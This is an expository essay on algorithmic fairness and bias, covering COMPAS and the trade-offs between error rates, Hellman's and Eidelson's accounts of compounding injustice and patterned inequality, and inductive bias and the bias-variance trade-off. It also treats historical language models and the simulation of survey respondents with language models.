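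The legal scholar Mayson writes about courts and police, which increasingly use software to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. She accepts that arrest records often exaggerate differences between Black and white Americans, and thinks nobody should base such estimates on records too distorted to correct. But some differences may remain even when the records are accurate. She does not see these as evidence of anything innate, because crimes of poverty are more common in groups that society has segregated and kept poor, and white men commit a disproportionate share of large financial crimes because they hold most of the senior jobs in finance. Going back to human judgment would not help, because a judge who relies on experience also generalises from the past, but less precisely and in a way that is harder to check.

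### COMPAS and its two kinds of accuracy

In 2016 ProPublica criticised COMPAS, software whose scores American courts use in decisions about bail, sentences and parole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, COMPAS does not use a defendant's race, and Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, cited this predictive parity in its defence. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had received a high-risk label at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants had more often received a low-risk label.

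Both sides had a point, and simple arithmetic connects their findings. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that error gaps like those ProPublica reported follow directly from using a tool with predictive parity on groups that reoffend at different rates. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Let PPV, or precision, be the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend, and let FNR, the miss rate, be the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom it labels high-risk. The 2017 version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* gives the relation between them:

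FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

To see why, take a group of N people. The tool correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) of them high-risk. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the ratio of wrong high-risk labels to correct ones, gives the number of people wrongly labeled high-risk. Dividing that by (1 − p)N, the number of people who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people:

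| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 350 | 210 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 150 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

A high-risk label is right 70% of the time in both groups. Yet someone in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get that label as someone in group B who will not.

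In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With the precision and miss rate of the example, these base rates would produce false positive rates of 31% and 19%. The actual false positive rate for Black defendants was closer to twice the rate for white defendants, partly because COMPAS missed more of the white defendants who reoffended, and a higher miss rate lowers the false positive rate. As Mayson points out, most such tools predict arrests rather than crime, so uneven policing could explain part of the difference in base rates. But the formula would apply even to a perfect record of crime. A tool could meet both Northpointe's standard and ProPublica's only if the base rates were equal or it made no mistakes.

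Making the rates equal across groups can also hurt people. In the example, a court could raise B's false positive rate to 30% by labelling another 120 harmless people in B high-risk, which would help no one in A. Mayson describes an experiment in which Richard Berk adjusted juvenile records so that a model predicted violent rearrests at the same rate for Black and white youths. The model then missed 98% of the Black youths whom police later arrested for violence and 92% of the white ones. Most violence is between people of the same race, and the Black youths were arrested for violence at a higher rate, so Mayson expects more of the missed crimes to have harmed Black victims.

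Some philosophers think Northpointe's kind of standard is right. *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) counts a procedure as non-discriminatory if its predictive values are equal across groups, and treats distributive justice as a separate question. Brian Hedden defends a similar standard, under which a score must match the actual chance of the outcome in every group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he uses an imaginary case in which the groups are the people in room A and those in room B.

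Few people would mind if room A had more false positives than room B. If they do mind the same gap in COMPAS, the reason must lie outside the arithmetic, either in how Black defendants came to have a higher base rate or in what happens when courts treat them as riskier. Hellman gives the first explanation, and Benjamin Eidelson, another legal scholar, gives the second.

### Compounding a past injustice

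Hellman argues that there is always a reason not to compound a past injustice, though other reasons can outweigh it. An act compounds an injustice if the person acting takes the wrong, or its direct effects, as a reason for the act, and the act makes the harm worse.

Her clearest example is Amy, whose partner has abused her. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that sets prices by risk will charge Amy more. Leaving her partner would not lower her premium, because women who leave are especially likely to be killed. The insurer did not abuse Amy, but by basing her premium on the abuse, it adds a financial burden to the violence she has already suffered.

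Aliyah's case extends the principle. She went to a school that was poor because the state had divided its resources unjustly, and she lacks the skills that employers want. An employer who rejects her for lacking these skills may know nothing about her school. The principle would seldom apply if it covered only decisions that use the injustice itself as a reason, as Amy's insurer does, so Hellman also includes decisions based on the direct effects of injustice. She argues that the employer is partly responsible for the further harm, though less so than the state, because it decides which skills to require and how much weight to give them, knowing that injustice has left some applicants without them. Including these effects matters a great deal for machine learning, because few datasets record injustices and many record their effects.

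Her third example shows how hard those effects are to avoid. Employers have discriminated against Darnell because he is Black, and he earns less as a result. A lender that wants to stop relying on income might use machine learning to find other predictors of repayment and settle on credit history, health and marital status. But low pay can damage a person's credit, the stress of discrimination can damage health, and men who earn less are less likely to marry. Hellman recommends explicitly telling the program to look for predictors that put historically disadvantaged groups at less of a disadvantage. If good ones exist, using them should reduce accuracy only slightly. A large loss of accuracy would show how much the lender's predictions had depended on past injustice.

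In practice, the principle may change few decisions. In Hellman's view, a woman whose abusive partner was himself abused has some reason to give him time to get help, but not enough reason to stay with him. An employer may have to favour Aliyah only if she is just slightly less skilled than the other candidates. Employers do not need proof that injustice caused an applicant's weakness, but the more likely it is that it did, the stronger their reason to favour the applicant.

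For the college, the principle supports some leniency towards members of group B who went to unjustly bad schools. It supports the same leniency towards members of group A from bad schools, and none towards members of B who went to excellent schools.

### Inequality that follows visible groups

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees that accurate selection can be wrong, but he objects to its effects on society. He calls inequality patterned when it follows visible social groups, such as those defined by race or sex. He argues that the same amount of inequality would do less harm if it did not follow such groups, and draws on earlier work by Glenn Loury, Elizabeth Anderson, Samuel Bagenstos and others to explain why.

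One reason is that stereotypes can be self-fulfilling. If fewer members of a group have some skill, employers may assume that an applicant from the group lacks it. Members of the group then gain less from learning the skill, so fewer of them learn it, and the employers' belief remains accurate. Disadvantage also does more damage when it is concentrated. Because Americans' neighbourhoods and social networks are largely divided by race, a Black worker who loses a job often has friends and relatives who are also struggling and cannot help them find another. Finally, people tend to interpret ambiguous evidence against a stigmatised group and to feel less sympathy for its troubles. Eidelson contrasts the American response to crack cocaine in Black communities with the response to opioids in white ones.

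Eidelson says the reason to reduce this pattern of gaps and stigma would be just as strong if it had arisen innocently. That reason also doesn't depend on whether a rejected applicant was personally wronged. Other people may be equally badly off and equally deserving of help, but helping them would not change the pattern.

Eidelson adds that selection by prediction favours advantaged groups even more than selection by actual performance would. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for 60 jobs. In group A, 80 went to a good school, and in group B, 40 did. In both groups, half of the applicants from good schools would do the job well, compared with a quarter of the others, so 45 members of A and 35 members of B would do well. An employer who knew who these 80 people were and chose among them at random would hire about 26 members of B. An employer who relied on an accurate prediction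 based on schooling would choose only among applicants from good schools, and would hire about 20 members of B. The employer could not distinguish the capable applicants from other schools from their less able classmates, and so would reject them all, including 15 members of B but only five of A.

Because the argument depends on effects, it can also count against measures meant to help a disadvantaged group. Eidelson imagines a bank that relaxes its rules so that more Black applicants get mortgages. If many of the new borrowers default and lose their homes, the change could make racial inequality worse, and his argument would support keeping the strict rules. Applying the argument requires forecasts that a bank may struggle to make. One firm's decisions also have very little influence on a national pattern, so the argument justifies laws and large public policies better than it shows what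 a single employer owes a single applicant.

### Is compounding a separate wrong?

Eidelson doubts that compounding an injustice is wrong in itself, and tries to explain Hellman's examples in other ways. Amy is badly off through no fault of her own, and many people think we should avoid adding to the burdens of anyone in that position, whether a wrong or a misfortune put them there. Eidelson calls this concern prioritarian regard.

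One can test this by imagining a woman whom an inherited illness has left as badly off as Amy, with the same risk of dying. If the insurer has equally strong reasons to spare her the higher premium, the fact that someone wronged Amy adds nothing. Hellman discusses Brett, a prisoner whose chance of parole falls because his father and brother are in prison, and says there may also be reasons not to compound misfortune. She limits her claim to injustice because she is more confident of it there. But if misfortune counted equally, her principle would have little to do with injustice in particular.

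Eidelson also suggests that when an insurer charges more because of abuse, it seems to accept the abuse as just another fact about risk. To show that this apparent acceptance is what troubles people, he describes a wealthy woman who recently came from Africa and has suffered little racial injustice. Someone denies her an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates that holds only because of injustice to others. The denial does not make any past injustice to her worse, but Eidelson finds it objectionable in the same way as Amy's premium.

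In Aliyah's case, the employer doesn't exploit an injustice, because her missing skills would matter just as much in a just society. Eidelson makes the point with a prisoner who is denied early release because he failed a personality test for violent tendencies. He would have passed if he had not been abused as a child. The state uses the test to assess his personality, whatever caused it. Eidelson thinks the state owes him exactly what it owes other prisoners who are as badly off, as responsible for their situation and as dangerous as he is.

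Eidelson makes the same point with one of Hellman's examples, a business that opens near a competitor that has been robbed. Hellman holds that the new business compounds the injustice of the robbery only if it takes the robbery, or the competitor's resulting difficulties, as a reason to open. Eidelson imagines a company that opens wherever it finds unmet demand. He thinks that staying away until the robbed shop recovered would be charity, and that other people need charity more.

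According to Eidelson, Hellman replied that she still thinks compounding is wrong whatever attitude it expresses, and that the two of them may have different intuitions. Hellman could also answer that Aliyah's employer chooses its criteria, but the company in Eidelson's example also chooses its criteria for opening a shop, so choice doesn't distinguish the two cases. It is more useful to compare Aliyah with an applicant whose skills are equally weak because of a long childhood illness. If Aliyah has a stronger claim on this employer, Hellman is right. But it is easier to see why she would have a stronger claim on the state, which underfunded her school. Hellman's argument is stronger in Amy's case, because the insurer uses the abuse itself.

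Lippert-Rasmussen makes a related criticism in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*. He separates the duty not to compound injustice from what he calls a proportionality duty, and argues that the first gets some of its appeal from the second. In an earlier manuscript, which Eidelson cites, Lippert-Rasmussen contrasted Hellman's duty with a duty not to cause further harm to people who are unjustly worse off. Suppose one employer rejects Aliyah for her weak skills and another rejects her because she cannot work at weekends, for reasons unrelated to her school. Only the first employer compounds the injustice. A duty like the one in the manuscript would count equally against both rejections, since Aliyah is just as badly off in each case.

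Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people can compound an injustice without showing disrespect, and that when they do, the proportionality duty fully explains whatever is wrong with it. He also distinguishes several versions of the duty not to compound injustice and finds that algorithm-assisted decisions rarely violate some of them. The more narrowly one defines the link between an old wrong and a new decision, the less the duty applies to ordinary predictions from skills, income or criminal records.

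### Where the explanations lead to different decisions

These explanations often agree. All of them count against rejecting a poor Black applicant whose unjustly bad school left her with weak skills. They come apart in other cases, such as that of a wronged person outside any disadvantaged group:

| Person rejected | Does it compound an injustice? | Does it add to patterned inequality? | Does it burden someone already badly off? |
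|---|---|---|---|
| A poor white man whose low test score results from abuse in childhood | Yes | No | Yes |
| A wealthy recent African immigrant, because of a generalisation about Black candidates | No | Yes | No |
| A woman too short for an unnecessary height rule in a mostly male job | No | Yes | Depends on her circumstances |

Hellman acknowledges that her principle does not cover height rules. Men and women differ in height for biological reasons, so a rule that excludes short applicants does not build on an earlier wrong. Eidelson can object to the rule because it keeps women out of jobs that few women hold.

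The bank's choice is harder if relaxing its mortgage rules would set Black borrowers back as a group, but Darnell would have repaid his loan. Eidelson's argument then supports the strict rules and provides no objection to rejecting Darnell. On Hellman's view, rejecting him because of the effects of discrimination still compounds an injustice against him, and the bank has to weigh that against the losses it expects.

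The two views also require different information. A developer who follows Hellman has to find out why a predictor works, and in particular whether injustice produced its link to the outcome. The training data rarely show this, so the developer needs historical or social research. A developer who follows Eidelson has to estimate how decisions will affect the distribution of jobs, loans or freedom between groups. Someone concerned only with the worst off needs to know how badly off each applicant is, and group membership matters only as evidence of that.

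None of these views requires anyone to falsify the record. Eidelson cites an argument by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that a decision-maker who cares about who makes up the chosen group should keep the most accurate predictor and change how they use it, such as by setting different thresholds. In the unequal-schooling world, the college could leave B's figure at 200 and still admit some applicants who fall slightly short. Unlike a college that raised the figure to 250, it would know how much preparation they lacked and could offer extra teaching.

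### Who should bear the cost

A lender or employer may object that it should not have to pay for wrongs it didn't commit, since the state underfunded Aliyah's school and other employers discriminated against Darnell. Hellman answers that she is asking the firm to consider only what its own decision adds to the harm, not to compensate anyone for what others did. The two differ in principle, but avoiding further harm can cost a firm as much as repairing the old harm. A bank that lends to Darnell despite a high risk of default could lose the whole loan.

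Sometimes a firm can spread the cost across all its customers. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers and that, if it charged by risk, 980 would pay $500 a year and 20 abused women would pay $750. If everyone paid the same, the premium would be $505. The extra $5 is a small burden, but a competitor could still attract the 980 by charging $500, leaving the first insurer with the customers who cost most. Hellman concludes that a law binding all insurers may be necessary. According to a 2015 article she cites, 42 American states had laws against at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

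Employers find it harder to spread the burden, and part of it may fall on another applicant. If an employer hires Aliyah over someone slightly more skilled, the person passed over is not responsible for the state of her school and may be poor too. Hellman accepts that employers prefer skilled applicants partly out of concern for others, as well as self-interest. That is one reason to expect her principle to decide only close cases.

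Eidelson thinks employers are involved because they control positions that shape the pattern, whether or not they helped to create it, and he does not assign costs according to guilt. He admits that money spent on changing who gets hired might do more good if it went directly to the worst off, who often lack the qualifications to benefit from hiring rules. But cash payments would leave the same kinds of people in the better jobs, and many of the stereotypes and separate social networks would remain. To change those things, a society would need employers to cooperate. Asking taxpayers to cover the cost, for instance by paying for training, would still be consistent with Eidelson's argument.

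The objection is weaker when the state makes the decision, because the state often had a part in the original injustice. The state can also choose how to respond to a prediction. Mayson proposes that courts and police respond to risk with support instead of restraint whenever possible. In the example of the two groups, the tool wrongly labels 150 members of A high-risk. If the label leads to jail, they lose their freedom over crimes they would not have committed. If it leads to help with housing or work, the mistake does them little harm, and the public pays for the help. Some people will still be too dangerous for support alone. The proposal is also of limited use to employers and colleges, because they have a fixed number of places, so every applicant they accept takes a place from someone else.

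## The view that bias is neutral in itself and often useful

Hellman and Eidelson each give a reason to object to certain decisions without having to call them biased. Some computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers go further and deny that bias is a fault in itself. They argue that nobody can learn from examples without bias, and that a biased estimate is often closer to the truth than an unbiased one.

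### Why learning needs a preference

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the training examples. *AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) recounts his argument that a learner without such a basis could not predict anything new.

Suppose a college records whether each applicant has good grades, has a strong reference and lives nearby. These three yes-or-no facts allow eight kinds of applicant. The college has seen students of six kinds and knows how each kind did. Four rules for predicting success or failure across all eight kinds fit everything the college has seen, because each of the two unseen kinds could go either way. For each unseen kind, two of the four rules predict success and two predict failure. Seeing more students of the six familiar kinds would not break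 the tie.

A learner that prefers simple rules can classify cases unlike any it has seen. If every kind of student in its data with good grades succeeded and every other kind failed, the simplest rule is that good grades lead to success, and the learner applies that rule to the unseen kinds. Mitchell listed other useful grounds for preferring some rules, including knowledge of the subject and of where the data came from. Debiasing therefore adds a bias in Mitchell's sense. A college that knows its reviewers marked group B down adds one when it prefers rules that allow for this. Blum and Stangl's equal opportunity constraint also adds one, because it selects a rule on grounds other than its fit to the data.

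Mitchell's argument supports having some preference, but not any particular one. One of the four rules is wrong about both unseen kinds, and a learner that prefers it does worse than one that makes no predictions. Waters and Honenberger make this point, and add that the preference counts as a bias only when judged against the training data alone. Given what people also know about grades and study, the choice may be exactly what the evidence supports. Gordon and desJardins, who broadened Mitchell's definition, treat choosing and evaluating biases as a critical task for an intelligent system.

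### Trading bias for accuracy

Another argument comes from statistics, and Stuart Geman and colleagues brought it to machine learning in 1992. Let f be a true value, f̂ an estimate of it from a random sample, and m the average of f̂ over all possible samples. The error f̂ − f is the sum of f̂ − m and m − f. If one squares this sum and takes the average, the cross term disappears, because f̂ − m averages zero:

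E[(f̂ − f)²] = (m − f)² + E[(f̂ − m)²].

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Someone who wants to predict a new outcome y = f + ε, where ε is random noise that averages zero and has variance σ², faces one more term:

E[(y − f̂)²] = bias² + variance + σ².

No method can remove the noise, but a method can reduce variance by accepting some bias. If the true value is 2 and an unbiased estimate has a variance of 9, its expected squared error, leaving noise aside, is 9. Halving every estimate lowers the average to 1, which adds a squared bias of 1, but it also cuts the variance to a quarter of 9, or 2.25. The biased estimate therefore has an expected squared error of 3.25, much lower than the unbiased estimate's 9.

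Halving pulls each estimate halfway towards zero. Pulling it halfway towards 10 instead would cut the variance just as much, but the average estimate would be 6, the squared bias 16 and the error 18.25, about twice that of the unbiased estimate. The benefit also depends on the amount of data. With nine times as much, the variance of the unbiased estimate would typically fall to 1, and halving would raise the error from 1 to 1.25. Waters and Honenberger conclude that this kind of bias is good only as a means of reducing variance, and that a model with less of both would be better still. Accepting bias to reduce variance is most likely to help when data are scarce or noisy, or when people will use the model in conditions unlike those it learned from.

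Psychologists have used the same reasoning to defend mental shortcuts, or heuristics. One heuristic, take-the-best, can help someone guess which of two cities is larger. The person first checks the most reliable clue, such as whether one city is a national capital, and moves on to the next only if that clue doesn't separate the cities. A statistical method such as multiple regression uses all the clues but has to estimate a weight for each, and with few examples the weights vary widely from sample to sample. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) review cases in which using less information, computation and time made judgments more accurate. In a later chapter, *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) reject the traditional view that heuristics are second-best methods that save effort but reduce accuracy. They do not claim that ignoring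 information always helps, and much of their research concerns which environments suit a given heuristic.

Lower average error can still leave some people much worse off. In 2020 the United Kingdom cancelled its school-leaving exams because of COVID-19, and an algorithm adjusted the grades teachers had given. Stinson (2022) reports in *Fuck the Algorithm* that, on average, grades rose at fee-paying schools and fell at state schools in poor neighbourhoods. If nobody at a school had ever earned the top grade, the model could not predict it for anyone there. Stinson argues that the model tied each student too closely to the school's history. Stinson does not blame the training data, which included every school's results, or the decision to use past results.

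A simplified version shows how such a model can look good on average. Suppose teachers' estimates of their students' marks are unbiased, with a variance of 100, and an algorithm moves each estimate halfway towards the school's past average of 60. Nineteen students deserve 60 and one deserves 90. For the nineteen, the expected squared error falls from 100 to 25. The twentieth now gets 75 on average, so the error rises to 225 + 25 = 250. The average error across the school drops from 100 to about 36, but the strongest student at this weak school loses 15 marks on average. At a school with a past average of 90, the same student would have lost none on average.

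### Asymmetries and what makes them bad

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in a 2022 book, describes bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. Calling a judge biased in this sense is always a criticism, but people also call a coin biased without criticising it. Kelly's explanation is that the coin breaks a symmetry that matters in the context, the equal chance of heads and tails. He thinks the biases people condemn typically break a symmetry too. A judge who gives women longer sentences than men for the same crime would be an example. Waters and Honenberger define bias, in all its uses, as the breaking of a relevant symmetry.

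They prefer this to the definition in Danks and London (2017), *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, which counts any deviation from a standard as bias. They object that this would make every crime a bias, because crimes deviate from the law. Their definition is narrower, but someone still has to choose the symmetry. For example, a bathroom scale that adds two kilograms to everyone's weight is equally wrong for all its users. It breaks a symmetry only if one compares how often it reads too high with how often it reads too low.

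Danks and London think developers should sometimes create a bias on purpose, such as a bias in processing that cancels a known fault in sampling. They also imagine a case in which people would trust self-driving cars only if the cars put their passengers' safety first. Even someone who thought all lives should count equally might then have reason to accept this preference, if more self-driving cars meant fewer deaths on the road.

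Their healthcare example is more doubtful. A program that allocates care will affect the population's future health, so its developers might train it on data that show the population as it ought to be. This would make the program statistically biased in order to meet a moral standard. But if injustice has made one group sicker, data in which all groups are equally healthy would hide that group's need. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients had more chronic illnesses than White patients, and a program that assumed equal illness would have sent them less help. Developers who add a bias for moral reasons have to check how it will affect the program's decisions.

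According to Waters and Honenberger, a bad asymmetry is almost always bad for at least one of three reasons: it represents something inaccurately, it treats people unfairly, or it violates a valid ideal of reasoning or procedure. The hospital software represented illness inaccurately. Nurses who favor a diagnostic machine over doctors more than the evidence warrants violate an ideal of reasoning, even when the machine is right. The reasons can overlap. Waters and Honenberger describe a charity whose rules rank requests for emergency food by need and then by distance. If its staff put requests from some places last no matter how great the need, they break the charity's procedure and may also treat the applicants unfairly.

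The moral argument in this scheme depends mostly on the word "unfair", which is not explained much. Waters and Honenberger accept a language model that links "prostate" more strongly with "male" than with "female", but reject one that does the same with "doctor". Where most doctors are men, both links can match the facts, so the difference between them may not be one of accuracy. Eidelson's point about self-fulfilling stereotypes could justify treating them differently, because a link between men and medicine can discourage women from becoming doctors, while a link between men and prostates has no similar effect. Waters and Honenberger say they mean their three reasons to guide the search for evidence, not to settle cases by themselves.

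### What a complaint of bias is about

The philosopher Louise Antony asked in 1993, "If bias is ubiquitous and ineliminable... what are we complaining about?" She answered that good biases lead towards the truth and bad ones lead away from it. This explains what is wrong with reviewers who overlook qualified applicants, but not what could be wrong with the insurer in Hellman's example, whose estimate of Amy's risk was correct.

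Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, considers a search engine that aims to give relevant results. It is neutral only if no value other than relevance affects the order of the pages. Phillips-Brown argues that no search engine can meet this condition, because relevance has several dimensions. Someone who types "hurricane" might want a page that explains what hurricanes are or one about whether global warming makes them worse. A person who is only exploring has no purpose that determines which page should come first, so a value other than relevance must determine the order.

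Ordering such pages at random would not make the engine neutral. Phillips-Brown compares the engine to a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If the newspaper gives each candidate the same chance, a Republican gets the interview two times out of three. If it gives each party the same chance, each Democrat has one chance in four and each Republican one in eight. The editors must decide whether to be neutral between candidates or between parties before they can draw lots.

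Phillips-Brown therefore separates two kinds of bias. In the first, a search engine systematically ranks less relevant pages above more relevant ones, and so fails on its own terms. The European Union found that Google had done this for its own shopping service, and fined it €2.42 billion in 2017. Foundem, a small British rival, had dropped from the top three Google results to the 70s in June 2006, while Yahoo and Microsoft still ranked it near the top. A company can avoid this kind of bias, so it makes sense to object to its existence. The second kind, other-values bias, occurs whenever any value besides relevance affects the ranking. Every search engine has it, so a critic has to say which value is affecting the ranking and explain why it should not.

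Such complaints can be reasonable. If a search engine gives a lot of weight to how prominent a subject is, and a small, little-known party ranks low as a result, the party can fairly object that the company could just as well have chosen a different weight. It could not make that objection if its pages were less relevant on every weighting. In another version of the argument, Phillips-Brown distinguishes values that override relevance from values that only supplement it where relevance doesn't settle the order. Overriding relevance is sometimes justified, as when a search engine refuses to show child pornography.

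The same problem arises when a court's software combines two risks into one score, an example Phillips-Brown also uses. Suppose one defendant has a 30% chance of reoffending and a 10% chance of missing a court date, and another has chances of 25% and 20%. The second defendant scores higher, by 45 to 40, if both risks count equally, but the first scores higher, by 100 to 95, if reoffending counts three times as much. All four predictions may be accurate. But if members of one group often miss court dates because they have no transport, equal weights will keep more of them in jail, and they can ask the court to justify that weighting.

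### Do inductive and social bias share only a name?

A critic could accept the points about estimation and hypotheses and still find them irrelevant to prejudice. Nobody who objected to the program at St George's wanted a program without preferences between rules. The argument that a model may keep its bias against women because learning needs bias uses the word in two senses, first for a preference between rules and then for prejudice. The trade-off between bias and variance does not excuse the student model described at the start either, because its 65% prediction for minority students matched the record and so had no statistical bias to trade.

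The critic is right that the argument is invalid. But the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argued in 2020 that the two kinds of bias are more closely related than the critic suggests, because social stereotypes can arise from the same inductive process as any other generalisation.

Suppose that in a college's files, everyone from group A went to a good school, everyone from group B went to a bad one, and only students from good schools succeeded. The rules "applicants from good schools succeed" and "applicants from group A succeed" then fit the files equally well, but only the first would admit an applicant from group B who went to a good school. The data cannot decide between the rules because the two columns are identical, and a preference for simple rules cannot either because each rule uses a single fact. Only someone who knows what the columns mean can point out that schools, unlike group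 membership, teach skills.

Therefore, no purely formal test will separate a harmless inductive bias from a stereotype. A developer could block the group rule by deleting the group column, but would need a moral or factual reason to delete that column rather than the other.

Stinson observes that Johnson considers only biased datasets, and argues that the choice of algorithm can also turn a neutral-looking preference into discrimination. One example is k-means, a standard method that sorts data into a chosen number of clusters, k, by keeping points close to the centre of their cluster. Ghadiri and colleagues showed that it can represent a small group poorly when that group lies far from a large, spread-out one. For example, if 50 people from a majority are at position 0 on a line, 50 are at position 4, and five people from a minority are at position 12, the two clusters with the smallest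 total squared distance split the majority and put the minority with the people at position 4. The total is about 291. The minority are then about 7.3 from their cluster's centre, while nobody in the majority is more than about 0.7 from theirs. Giving the minority its own cluster would leave nobody more than 2 from their centre, but k-means doesn't choose this because the total would be 400. Ghadiri and colleagues changed what the method minimises, and the fair version gave each group a cluster.

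Even alphabetical order can have a similar effect. In 2020 Toronto-area school boards assigned online pupils to classes by surname before they had hired enough teachers. Pupils whose names began with Z, most of them Chinese Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. Stinson once supervised a university exam where students were seated by surname. The students with Z surnames were also nearly all Asian, but they had the same desks and lighting as everyone else, and nobody was disadvantaged. The rule was the same in both cases, but it was objectionable in Toronto because it delayed one group's lessons.

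The instruction to "reduce bias" is therefore incomplete. Developers need a standard to measure bias against and a reason why departing from it is bad in the case at hand. People who defend a bias also need both, since the fact that some biases are useful is no evidence that a given bias is.

History can justify suspecting that a disparity is unjust, even without a complete theory of justice or a detailed examination of the case. Danks and London give the example of two American professions, aerospace engineering, where women made up 7.8% of the workforce, and speech and language pathology, where they made up 97%. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, and neither proves that anyone was wronged. But employers have a long record of discriminating against women and no comparable record of discriminating against men, so Danks and London think the shortage of women in engineering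 is more likely to reflect discrimination than the shortage of men in speech pathology. They add that unfair barriers may also keep men out of speech pathology, and that finding out would take more facts than the percentages.

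## The view that a model should reproduce the record as it is

A developer needs a reason to keep an inherited bias, and that reason usually comes from the model's purpose. Waters and Honenberger accept historical bias in data used to represent the past, but think it may be unfair in data used to predict the future. Historians have the clearest case for keeping the bias, because the prejudices of earlier writers are part of what they study.

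### Models that stop at a date

A historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot forget the war that followed, and a current chatbot has similar hindsight because its training data covers later events. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight. They trained Ranke-4B, a family of models that learn only from text written before a fixed date. In their view, such models reproduce a period's beliefs, uncertainties and moral judgments more reliably than a modern model prompted to role-play.

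Two larger models followed in 2026. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented talkie in April, and *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presented TypewriterLM in June. The table gives the models' sizes in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cut-off | Makers' response to offensive output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
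| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | Plan to admit only researchers |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, 97.7% from Harvard Library's books | 1913 | Acknowledge it; plan warnings and guardrails for future releases |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law | 1930 | Warn users; later added a filter |

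SourcePulse's *history-llms*, a summary of the Ranke-4B project page, describes the racism and misogyny in the models' output as a feature, because it lets researchers study how people expressed such views. The developers also try to change the moral judgments the models learned in pretraining as little as possible.

That is difficult, because a model needs further training before it can hold a conversation, and the examples usually come from modern people or models. Levine and colleagues took theirs from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and guides to letter-writing, but then used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers. An early version wrote in listicles after this stage. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting an example answer only if its words, apart from a short list of function words such as "the", came from a historical passage.

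Both teams tested the cut-off by measuring how improbable descriptions of events were under the model. A text of n bytes with probability P scores −log₂P / n bits per byte, so a 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ scores 1.2. Scores rose for events after the cut-off, whereas those of a modern model, Llama 3.1, stayed fairly flat. But some later text had got into the training data. TypewriterLM produced an answer about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Luo and colleagues traced to library records that date a journal by its first volume. They warn that later social values may have got in too and would be harder to detect, so a historian who found the model surprisingly tolerant could not be sure that the tolerance came from 1913.

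A cut-off also sets only the latest date of the training text. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that talkie sometimes names Herbert Hoover as the current American president and sometimes James Buchanan, with Abraham Lincoln expected to succeed him. Its answers therefore mix the outlooks of several generations.

In *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026), the historians and computing researchers Polay, Farr and Jack criticise the record itself. Talkie's corpus seems to leave out handwritten sources, and they think white, male and elite writers probably dominate it. Talkie's makers had described guardrails as putting "their thumb on the scale". Polay and colleagues reply that the choice of texts had already done that. They also object to the public chatbot, which has the tagline "an LM from 1930". It said it would not let a Black professor teach its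 child. It also called women intellectually inferior, and a casual user has no reason to read that as the opinion of a narrow group. The filter hides such answers behind a button marked "Show it anyway", without explaining whose views they are.

Göttlich and colleagues concede part of this, reporting an argument by Ahmad, a researcher, that historical models are never neutral reconstructions because they depend on which documents survived and were digitised. But these gaps in the corpus don't justify making the answers milder, because a politer talkie would represent elite writers less accurately and still wouldn't represent anyone else. Polay and colleagues mainly ask the team to release the training data and design its models with archivists and historians, which would help scholars judge whose past a model represents.

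### Simulated survey respondents

Political scientists have a similar reason to keep group differences when they use a model to imitate living people. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could stand in for survey respondents. They wrote short first-person descriptions of real participants in the American National Election Studies, using each one's race, age, sex, party, ideology and other details. They then had the model complete a sentence about how each person had voted, and compared the probabilities it gave the two main candidates.

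The simulated vote matched the real one for 85% to 89% of respondents in the elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The match for 2020 is the most impressive, because GPT-3's training text ended before that election. Still, the model overestimated Donald Trump's share among that year's respondents, at 47% instead of 41%, and it did much worse with people who leaned towards neither party. In another test, the researchers asked for four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Human judges thought a person had written GPT-3's lists about 61% of the time, compared with 62% for real ones.

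Argyle and colleagues call this property algorithmic fidelity. They argue that a model has many biases, each tied to a kind of person, rather than one overall bias, and that researchers can call up the one they need by describing that kind of person. Removing the differences between groups would ruin the method. If 90% of one group and 45% of another group of the same size support a candidate, a model that gave 67.5% for both would produce the correct total but the wrong figure for each group.

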